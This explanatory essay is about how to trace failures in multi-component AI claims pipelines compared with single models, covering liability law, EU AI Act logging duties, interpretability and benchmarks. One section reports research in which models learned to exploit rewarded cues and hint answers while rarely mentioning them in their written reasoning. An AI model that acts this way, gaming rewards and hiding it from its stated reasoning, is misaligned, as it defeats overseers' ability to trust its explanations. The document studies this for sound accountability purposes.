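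The Supreme Court of California extended the rule to a group of defendants in Ybarra v. Spangard (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what happened. At the retrial, nearly all of them testified to seeing nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge found against them all, quite possibly including some who had done nothing wrong.

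The claims pipeline is a little like that operating theatre, since several firms handle the claim and an outsider cannot see what each does. But language models make some mistakes even when everyone has taken care, so a court could not easily infer negligence from one wrong answer.

Joint and several liability lets a claimant recover the whole loss from any one of the parties liable for it. In Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co. (1952), salt water from two companies' pipelines ran into a man's lake and killed his fish. The Supreme Court of Texas held that he could sue either company for all the damage, even though nobody could tell which company had killed which fish. Many American states have since restricted this rule.

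The owner of the lake at least knew that both companies had contributed. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet from one of their guns hit his eye. He could not prove whose pellet it was, so the Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one could prove that it was not his. This reasoning would not help against the suppliers of the Reader and the Retriever if only one component had malfunctioned, because both hunters had been careless, whereas one of the suppliers would have done nothing wrong.

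The same court went further in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), a case about DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The claimant blamed it for a tumour she developed as an adult. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove it had not made the pills her mother took. A company with 20 per cent of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million loss.

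Many American courts have rejected market-share liability, and it would rarely suit a composed pipeline. The rule relies on the products being interchangeable, so that market share is a fair guide to who probably caused the harm. A reader and a retriever do different jobs, so their sales don't indicate which one failed. The rule might fit a system that splits its requests among several companies hosting the same open model, although Gao and colleagues found that such companies do not always serve identical models.

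### A valve that opens too soon

The EU's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. It treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, so the company that provides the Decider can count as a manufacturer.

The directive would not help with the €600 overpayment. It compensates people, not firms, and covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that nobody uses professionally, so a purely financial loss does not qualify. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

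Suppose the insurer also gives its policyholders a smart water valve under its own brand. After a leak, the Reader extracts the repaired pipe's pressure limit from the plumber's form, and the Retriever looks up the water pressure in the building. The Decider is supposed to open the valve only if the pipe can hold that pressure. In one home the pipe can hold 2 bar and the building's pressure is 4 bar, but the Decider opens the valve. The pipe bursts and ruins €12,000 worth of the homeowner's furniture.

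The Reader may have reported 7 instead of 2, the Retriever may have returned an old figure of 1 bar, or the Decider may have made a mistake in comparing the correct figures. The log contains only the final decision, so nobody can tell which of these happened.

The homeowner can sue the insurer, which counts as the valve's manufacturer because it put its name on the product. She has to prove that she suffered damage, that the valve was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable for any defective component it built in, so the insurer cannot avoid liability by blaming the Reader. The homeowner also does not have to identify which component was defective.

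The homeowner can also sue a component's manufacturer, but only if that component was defective and made the valve defective. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect came from the valve's design or from the insurer's instructions. For example, the Reader's supplier might prove that the insurer had told it to return a number even when the handwriting was unclear. If both the insurer and the supplier are liable, she can claim the full €12,000 from either.

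### Getting hold of the evidence

If the homeowner presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the directive requires the insurer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. This can include documents the insurer must compile for the case. The court can require the insurer to present the evidence clearly, and it can limit who sees trade secrets. These duties apply to defendants, while national law governs disclosure by anyone else. If the Reader's supplier holds the missing log, the homeowner may have a reason to sue the supplier as well.

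The directive also lets a court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The insurer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The valve was defective |
| The valve breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The valve was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The valve was defective |
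| The valve was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. The homeowner can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the system works. The insurer can rebut any of these presumptions, but evidence that the Reader was working properly would not be enough to clear the valve as a whole.

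The insurer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be hard to maintain because language models are well known to make occasional mistakes. Under the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm it causes. For harms the directive covers, this largely avoids the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because the homeowner does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen this particular mistake.

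Which rules apply depends on when the valve reached the market. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. Some governments have left themselves little time; Germany's, for example, approved its bill only in December 2025. If a country is late, the homeowner may have to depend on older national law, because a claimant generally cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private firm.

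### What the AI Act adds to the record

The EU's AI Act requires some firms to keep the kind of log that the insurer lacked. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components and a list of sensitive uses. The list includes assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance but not paying claims, so the Act probably does not cover the original claims pipeline.

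The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum fields, such as the database searched and the people who verified the result, only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. For other systems, it does not specifically require records of each component's version or the outputs passed between components. A provider could therefore record a good deal and still omit what an investigator needs to determine whether the Reader or the Retriever was at fault.

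*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The clerk with twenty seconds to check each claim is an example. But a court might not read this much into Article 12, whose general wording mentions none of these problems.

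Article 19 requires the provider, roughly the firm that develops a system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both periods can be longer if the system's purpose requires it, and financial institutions keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

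Six months is short compared with the time allowed for a lawsuit. Under the product liability directive, the homeowner has three years from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue, up to a general limit of ten years after the valve reached the market. If a firm lawfully deletes its logs after seven months and she sues after eight, she probably cannot use the presumption about withheld evidence, because that presumption applies to evidence the firm still has. Under the directive's introductory text, courts should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but this rule does not clearly cover a product that recorded the events and later lost the records.

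*Article 25* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the components covered. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. The agreement is meant for compliance, so the insurer would be wise to add a clause about sharing logs after an accident.

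A firm can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or putting an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then give the new provider its technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and how it can fail, and access for testing. But it can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A model company could do this in its standard terms, although it might lose customers who want a high-risk use. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns more generally that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act suggest.

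None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the compliance problems behind the amendment partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. So for about a year after the new liability rules take effect, a claimant will not be able to argue that a system was defective because it lacked the logging the AI Act requires.

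### Why not let the integrator pay first?

The homeowner may recover her €12,000 even if nobody finds out which component failed. This suggests that accountability does not require identifying the faulty component. The integrator is easy to find, and it chose the components and decided what to log. A court can demand an explanation from it and make it pay, which satisfies Bovens's definition of accountability. The integrator can then try to recover the money from its suppliers, but if its records are too poor to prove which one was at fault, it bears the loss itself, which gives it a good reason to keep better records.

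Ordinary contracts often work the same way. When the corrected Reader and the old tax instruction left a claimant with €800 instead of €1,000, her policy still entitled her to the other €200. She would not need to mention either component in court to claim it.

This seems right for the injured person. Reed and colleagues object to placing all the responsibility on one firm, and would consider what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. But if a court had to settle those questions before awarding compensation, the homeowner would have to wait while the firms argued. It is fairer to compensate the homeowner first and let the firms argue afterwards, provided that they can.

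### Why the firms still need an answer

In Merryweather v Nixan (1799), one of two wrongdoers had paid all the damages for harm to a mill, and the English court refused to make the other contribute. Legislation later reversed this rule, and English courts now divide such a loss according to what is fair given each party's responsibility for the damage. They therefore still have to decide how to measure responsibility.

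After an insurer has paid the homeowner, the directive lets it pursue the other liable firms under national law. But the Reader's supplier is liable only if the Reader was defective, and the log does not show whether it was. The insurer could easily end up bearing the full €12,000. Its position is even weaker for the original €600 overpayment, because there is no injured customer for the directive to protect. To recover that money from a supplier, the insurer would normally have to prove that this particular supplier broke its contract.

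Proving which component failed may not be enough to recover the money. The directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to seek recourse from a small company whose software it builds into its product. To count as small, the company must have had fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover or assets when it put the component on the market. If the Retriever's contractor has such an agreement, the insurer cannot recover from the contractor even with proof that the Retriever caused the flood.

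Larger suppliers often limit their liability in their standard terms. The directive prevents a firm from using such terms against the injured person, but not necessarily against another firm. If the Decider's provider limits its liability to the past year's fees, and the insurer paid €900 in fees that year, the insurer might recover only €900 of its €12,000.

Insurance against these losses also works better when the insurer can tell which component was at fault. Suppose valves like this one flood 100 homes a year at €12,000 each, and the Reader causes 70 of the floods and the Retriever 30. A liability insurer that can't tell which component caused which flood might charge each supplier for half the total, or €600,000. The Reader's supplier could spend €300,000 on an improvement that would prevent 35 floods and save €420,000. But with the losses split equally, its bill would fall by only €210,000,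 so it would lose money on the improvement.

To set a fair premium, the liability insurer needs only a reasonable estimate of each component's share of the fault over many floods, and replaying a sample of them in detail might be enough. Deciding who pays for a particular flood is more demanding, because a supplier whose component causes most floods can still reasonably object to paying for this one on that basis alone.

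Repair sometimes doesn't require identifying the faulty component either. The insurer could add a simple mechanical device that shuts off the water when the flow suddenly rises, which would limit the damage whichever component had failed. But if the Retriever's database has the wrong pressure for a whole street, the insurer needs to know that before the next plumber's visit.

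## Are failures easier to attribute in separate services than in a single model?

An insurer could replace all four components with one large model that takes the claim form and the policy library and returns a payment. This would make attribution easier in one sense, because the insurer would have only one supplier to pursue. But the insurer's own out-of-date library could still cause a failure, and engineers would still need to know what to repair.

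If the only output is a payment of €1,600, investigators cannot tell what went wrong. The model may have misread the loss as €1,700 and used the old deductible of €100, or misread it as €1,800 and used the current deductible of €200. Or it may have had the right figures and subtracted incorrectly.

### The argument for separate services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could be a collection of services instead of one general agent. Each service would do a bounded task, and developing new services would be one of those tasks.

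Drexler thinks it would be "unwise to assume pervasive transparency" in AI systems of any kind, but he claims that opaque algorithms are "compatible with transparency at higher levels of system functionality". Even if nobody understands how each service works inside, developers can decide what information each component receives and what it learns to do, and they can monitor what passes between components. At the insurer, perhaps nobody knows how the Reader turns a scan into a number, but anyone with the trace can see that its output was €1,700.

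A single model that does the whole job still has to read the form, find the clause and do the subtraction. According to Drexler, to build a complex task into one black box is "to reproduce the task structure inside the box while making its organization opaque".

Separate components are also easier to test. The insurer could give the Reader 1,000 forms with known amounts and count how often it mistakes a 2 for a 7. It could then try a rival product on the same forms and switch if the rival did better. With a single model, engineers could ask for a transcription of each form, but the model might read a form differently when it also has to calculate a payment. They also couldn't replace the model's form reading without replacing the whole model.

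Boundaries between components can also rule out some components as the cause of a failure. Drexler points out that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. If the Decider never sees the claim form, it cannot have misread the handwriting. He adds that a component may infer some of what it was not given, so this reasoning has limits. For instance, the Decider might guess a common deductible.

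He also suggests giving a system an efficient outside tool for some part of its work. With the right training pressures, the system will not develop the same ability internally, and its use of the tool will be visible. For example, an insurer could give the Decider a calculator. The trace would then contain the two numbers and the result, so a wrong subtraction would be easy to spot.

These arguments are about understanding, testing and controlling AI systems. Drexler mentions debugging only to say that watching which services a system calls "could be useful" for it. Concluding that failures are easier to attribute in separate services requires a further step. He also accepts that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, though he thinks developers could avoid this more easily than they could control a self-modifying agent.

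Drexler addresses accountability more directly in a later essay. He proposes "open agencies", in which some models suggest plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen actions. He argues that accountability relationships are a reason not to merge planning, decision-making, performance, reporting and auditing into "a single opaque process". This seems right as a point about organisation, because an auditor is of little use if she is part of the process she audits, but the essay contains no measurements.

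The same essay says that the architecture describes roles, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. The related post *Role Architectures* describes giving models roles with "designated inputs and action spaces". The insurer could therefore use one model four times, with different instructions and inputs each time. The hand-overs would remain visible, but the four roles would probably share the model's weaknesses.

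### Testing a single model from outside

Engineers can learn a fair amount about a single model by changing what they give it. They could type the €1,200 clearly on the form, delete the old clause from the library, or do both. The three explanations for the €1,600 payment predict different results:

| Change | Read €1,700, used old clause | Read €1,800, used current clause | Right figures, repeatable calculation error |
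|---|---|---|---|
| Type the loss clearly | €1,100 | €1,000 | €1,600 |
| Delete the old clause | €1,500 | €1,600 | €1,600 |
| Do both | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,600 |

These tests need only the original inputs and enough repeated runs to allow for randomness, not access to the model's internals. They work well here because each part of the job depends on a different input. They would be less informative if the model identified the right loss and clause but misunderstood how the clause applies to the loss, since no single document would be the obvious one to change. Changing a document can also alter the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the suspected mistake.

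### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A single model might write that the loss is €1,700 and the deductible €100, which looks just like the hand-overs in the pipeline. But the model may not have reached its answer through these steps.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

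In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in environments that rewarded an incorrect answer if the model followed a certain cue. The models learned to exploit the cue on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Similarly, an insurer's model might be influenced by a covering letter in which the claimant asks for €1,600, yet write a tidy calculation that never mentions the letter.

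Both models date from early 2025. A model can easily use a multiple-choice hint without writing anything down, but it probably depends more on its written steps when a task is too long to complete without them.

The insurer can test whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. It could stop the model after the words "the loss is €1,700", change the figure to €1,200 and let the model continue. If the payment falls to €1,100, the written figure affects the answer. If the payment stays at €1,600, the model may be relying on something else, perhaps the figure on the form. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used edits of this kind and found that models' dependence on their written steps varied greatly from task to task. An outside customer may be unable to run the test, because some providers show only a summary of the reasoning.

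Failures are easier to attribute in a pipeline than in a single model if the pipeline's boundaries are strict. If the Reader's figure is the only information about the loss that the Decider receives, any correct use of the loss has to rely on that figure. A single model always has the form as input, so it can reach its decision without using the figure it wrote. But many pipelines give every component the original request and all earlier messages. If the Decider also receives the form, it too can decide without using the Reader's figure, and the recorded hand-over may be no more informative than a single model's written reasoning.

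### Tracing the calculation inside a model

Researchers can also examine the calculation itself. In 2025, Anthropic published a method that draws an "attribution graph" for one answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has four main steps:

1. Train a substitute for part of the model that expresses its internal numbers as "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas.
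2. Run the model on one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
3. Remove the weak links and group similar features, so that a person can read the graph.
4. Suppress or replace some features in the original model to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. Replacing features inside a model is like replaying a pipeline with one component's output changed.

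The model added 36 and 59 using one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as schools teach. An investigator who relies on a model's written explanation of a wrong subtraction could therefore be misled by a plausible account of a calculation that never took place.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on their own judgement of what counts as insight, so we can't compare it with the accuracy scores for reading logs. Even the successful graphs covered only part of the calculation, since the substitute leaves some of the model's activity unexplained. The original method also did not explain how the model selected which earlier words to attend to. A graph for a prompt of a few dozen words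 could take hours to interpret, and a claim form and a policy may contain thousands.

A probe like those Zheng and colleagues trained to find faulty steps may be enough to answer a narrower question. In 2019, Drexler similarly suggested testing whether an opaque representation contains some piece of information by training another system to extract it. The insurer's engineers could look for signs of €1,700 or €1,200 in the model's activations. But if they found both, they would still have to change the activations to learn which figure the model had used.

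A model's internal parts also don't necessarily correspond to jobs a contract would name. Drexler describes a translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks that learned to divide up the work by themselves. They specialised in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning rather than in tasks a manager would recognise. Even with a perfect map of the single model, an auditor might therefore find no part that could be identified as the Retriever.

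### Tracing a mistake to the training data

Another possible cause is the training data. If the single model often reads a handwritten 2 as a 7, a firm that supplied training images may have mislabelled them. The direct test is to retrain the model without that firm's images, but that is far too expensive for a large model.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Giving one training example $z$ slightly more weight changes a score $f$, such as the model's preference for reading a 7, at roughly the rate

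$$I(z)=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

$\nabla L(z)$ and $\nabla f$ describe how the error on the example and the score change with the model's weights. The matrix $H$ describes how the training error curves as the weights change. A large positive result means that emphasizing the example more in training would have made the model more likely to read a 7.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied an approximation of this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that influence was usually spread over many training texts, so there may be no single document to blame. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary text search was better than their influence method at finding documents that stated a fact,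 but worse at finding documents that affected the model's prediction. A document that contains a false statement may therefore not be what caused the model to make it.

These methods have no overall success rate like the one for naming a faulty component, because checking their answers on a large model would mean retraining it many times. They also require the training data, which a commercial provider is unlikely to share. Training data may explain why a model tends to misread a certain digit, but it can't show whether the model misread one on claim 4817, which is what the auditor needs to know. Separating the services doesn't remove the difficulty of tracing errors to training data, because the pipeline's Reader also learned from data, but the investigator at least knows whose training data to ask about.

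### What the accuracy figures compare

TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, includes two multi-agent systems and one single-agent system, so it seems at first to test the two architectures. The table shows how often GPT-4o named the right component and the right step when given full traces and either the correct answer or the test results.

| How GPT-4o read the trace | Captain-Agent (team assembled for each task) | Magentic-One (fixed team) | SWE-Agent (single agent) |
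|---|---|---|---|
| Opened steps as needed | 67.1% / 30.6% | 67.0% / 30.8% | 63.6% / 29.6% |
| Whole log at once | 64.7% / 29.4% | 58.2% / 25.2% | 63.6% / 29.6% |
| Step by step | 57.7% / 22.4% | 63.7% / 20.9% | 61.4% / 6.8% |
| Halving | 25.9% / 14.1% | 38.5% / 13.2% | 52.3% / 11.4% |

The multi-agent systems' apparent slight advantage in the first row is uncertain because SWE-Agent has only 44 failures in the benchmark. Its step accuracy of 29.6 per cent corresponds to 13 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 44 per cent. The order also depends on the method. With halving, GPT-4o named the right component most often for the single agent. When it could re-run parts of the task, it found the right step in 34.1 per cent of SWE-Agent's failures and about 33 per cent of the others.

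The tasks also differ. SWE-Agent repairs software and has test results to use, while the other two systems mostly gather information to answer questions. Even with thousands of failures, the benchmark could not separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the task.

More importantly, SWE-Agent is also modular. It uses one agent, but the benchmark treats its planning, coordination and tool use as separate components and records the input and output of every language model call. The table therefore compares three modular systems and provides no evidence about a model that does the whole task internally.

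Differences within a system were larger than most of those in the first row. For Magentic-One, the investigating model found the decisive step in 8 per cent of cases when that step came in the first third of the run, 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that early planning mistakes often have no visible effect until a later action fails. Seeing what one component hands to the next does not help much if the mistake still looks reasonable at that point.

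### Evidence from microservices

Software companies have faced a similar choice for years, and many have divided large programs into microservices, small programs that communicate over a network. Engineers can inspect each service's code, and the services usually exchange data in fixed formats, so tracing failures should be easier than in a pipeline of language models.

In *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems* (2018), Zhou, Peng and colleagues studied how developers find faults in such systems. They collected 22 typical faults from companies and reproduced them in TrainTicket, a ticket-booking system with 41 services, then had developers debug them with different kinds of logs and traces. They concluded that better tracing and visualisation could improve on the industry's usual practice, but that developers also needed more intelligent tools.

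In one of the 22 cases, users saw messages out of order because nothing controlled the sequence in which the services delivered them. An engineer could examine each service separately without finding the mistake. Splitting a system into more services creates more places for such faults. Forty-one services form 820 possible pairs, compared with six for the insurer's four components, although most pairs in a large system never communicate directly.

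OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tests whether language models can diagnose 335 failures in three large business systems. The models have to search more than 68 gigabytes of logs, performance measurements and traces for details such as the component at fault and the time and cause of the failure. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34 per cent of the cases. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a score of about 35 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

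Tracing failures can be difficult even with separate services and detailed records. A low score doesn't show that a single program would have been easier to diagnose, because the benchmark has no single-program version of the same systems. Large companies also tend to divide the systems that are already the most complicated.

### Sentences and typed records

Microservices do have one feature that the insurer could copy. A typed interface specifies which fields a message must contain and what kind of value each may hold. Instead of writing "the loss seems to be about 1,700, and here is the clause on deductibles", the Reader and the Retriever would fill in records like these:

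| Field | Required value | Value in this run | Would an automatic check object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before tax | Amount in euros | 1,700 | No |
| Deductible | Amount in euros | 100 | No |
| Clause valid until | A date after the loss | A date before the loss | Yes |
| Source of the loss | Position on the form | Page 1, box 7 | No |

The check on the date would stop the old clause before the Decider used it, and the record would show that the clause came from the Retriever. The misread loss would still get through, because €1,700 is a valid amount, but the last field would lead an investigator directly to the handwritten digit.

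Typed fields also help settle what a component was supposed to do. In the earlier tax example, the Reader returned the invoice total and the Decider silently removed the tax. If the field had been called "loss before tax", returning the total would clearly have been a fault in the Reader, and the two suppliers would have had less room to argue about whose component should have removed the tax.

Sentences are weaker evidence because they can carry doubts, assumptions and instructions that nobody specified. The word "about" might mean that the Reader was unsure of the digit, or it might mean nothing. The next component has to interpret it, so the sender and the receiver can share the blame for a misunderstanding. Ma and colleagues note that this kind of misalignment between agents can make it unclear which one was responsible. Drexler says that a plan must be interpretable by the components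 that carry it out, but adds "with caveats" for human readers.

The results from TraceElephant fit this explanation. In Captain-Agent, the investigating model correctly identified data-processing components as the ones at fault in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for web-search components. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that a program that fails to read a file leaves a clear trace, while search results are often ambiguous text. This interpretation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it, because the two kinds of component also make different mistakes.

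Converting everything into fields can lose information. A claimant may explain that the damage happened in two stages, a month apart, but a form with one box for the date can't record that. The insurer could keep the original text alongside the fields, but then it would have to decide whether later components may read it. Letting them read it would give up some of the strict separation that makes the hand-overs useful as evidence.

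Even a typed interface only narrows the search. If the Reader is a large image-reading model, nobody may be able to explain why it output a 7, and tracing the mistake inside it raises all the difficulties of a single-model system on a smaller scale. This matters a great deal to the supplier, who has to repair the Reader, but may not matter to an insurer who wants to know which supplier to call.

### The missing comparison

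*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) studies pipelines of language models with fixed roles and compares their performance with that of monolithic models. It does not compare how easily an investigator can trace failures in each. The paper also cites evidence that multi-agent systems can do worse than a simpler single agent, because coordination takes effort and errors spread from one agent to the next.

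A direct test would give both architectures the same tasks and the same faults. The insurer could use a few thousand old claims with known correct payments and build four systems from the same underlying model:

| System | What the investigator can read besides the inputs and the payment |
|---|---|
| Single model, answer only | Nothing |
| Single model with written reasoning | The reasoning |
| Pipeline with free-text hand-overs | Each component's message |
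| Pipeline with typed hand-overs | Each component's record |

A comparison of only two systems might favor the pipeline simply because it records its intermediate results. If investigators did equally well with the second and third systems, the insurer could get much the same benefit by asking a single model to write out its steps. If they did better only with the typed pipeline, the format of the hand-overs would probably matter more than the number of components.

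A large experiment is feasible, since Zhang and colleagues produced more than 2,000 labelled failures for AgenTracer. But it is hard to plant the same faults in both architectures. An experimenter can change the Reader's output in the middle of a run, whereas a single model has no Reader, so the faults would have to enter through something both architectures share. Smudging a digit on the form or putting an old clause in the library is easy. To plant a calculation error, the experimenter could train the Decider and the single model on the same wrong subtractions, then check that both had learned the error to the same degree.

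Both teams would choose from the same list of causes, such as a misread loss, an out-of-date clause, a wrong subtraction, or several of these together. If they had to name a component instead, the single model's failures could not be diagnosed, because it has no separate components. If the team examining the single model may see its weights, the team examining the pipeline should see the weights of every component. The same applies to written reasoning, which the pipeline's components can also produce. Each team would get the same amount of time and computing for each failure.

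The experiment would need about 390 failures from each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as 50 versus 60 per cent accuracy at the usual significance level, and TraceElephant has 220 in total.

The experiment should also count how often each system fails, because a system whose failures are easier to attribute can still leave more of them unexplained. Suppose that, on 10,000 claims, the pipeline fails 600 times and investigators find the cause of 70 per cent of those failures, while the single model fails 300 times and they find the cause of half. That leaves 180 unexplained failures in the pipeline and 150 in the single model. Some of the pipeline's failures would come from interactions that a single model doesn't have, and testing with planted faults alone would miss them.

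The planted faults should therefore be only part of the test. For natural failures, where nobody knows the cause in advance, the insurer could ask each team to recommend a repair, make the repair, and count the errors that remain on a fresh set of claims. This works for both architectures and doesn't depend on anyone's definition of the decisive step. It would also include the cost of each repair, which might be a new Reader for the pipeline and another round of training for the single model.
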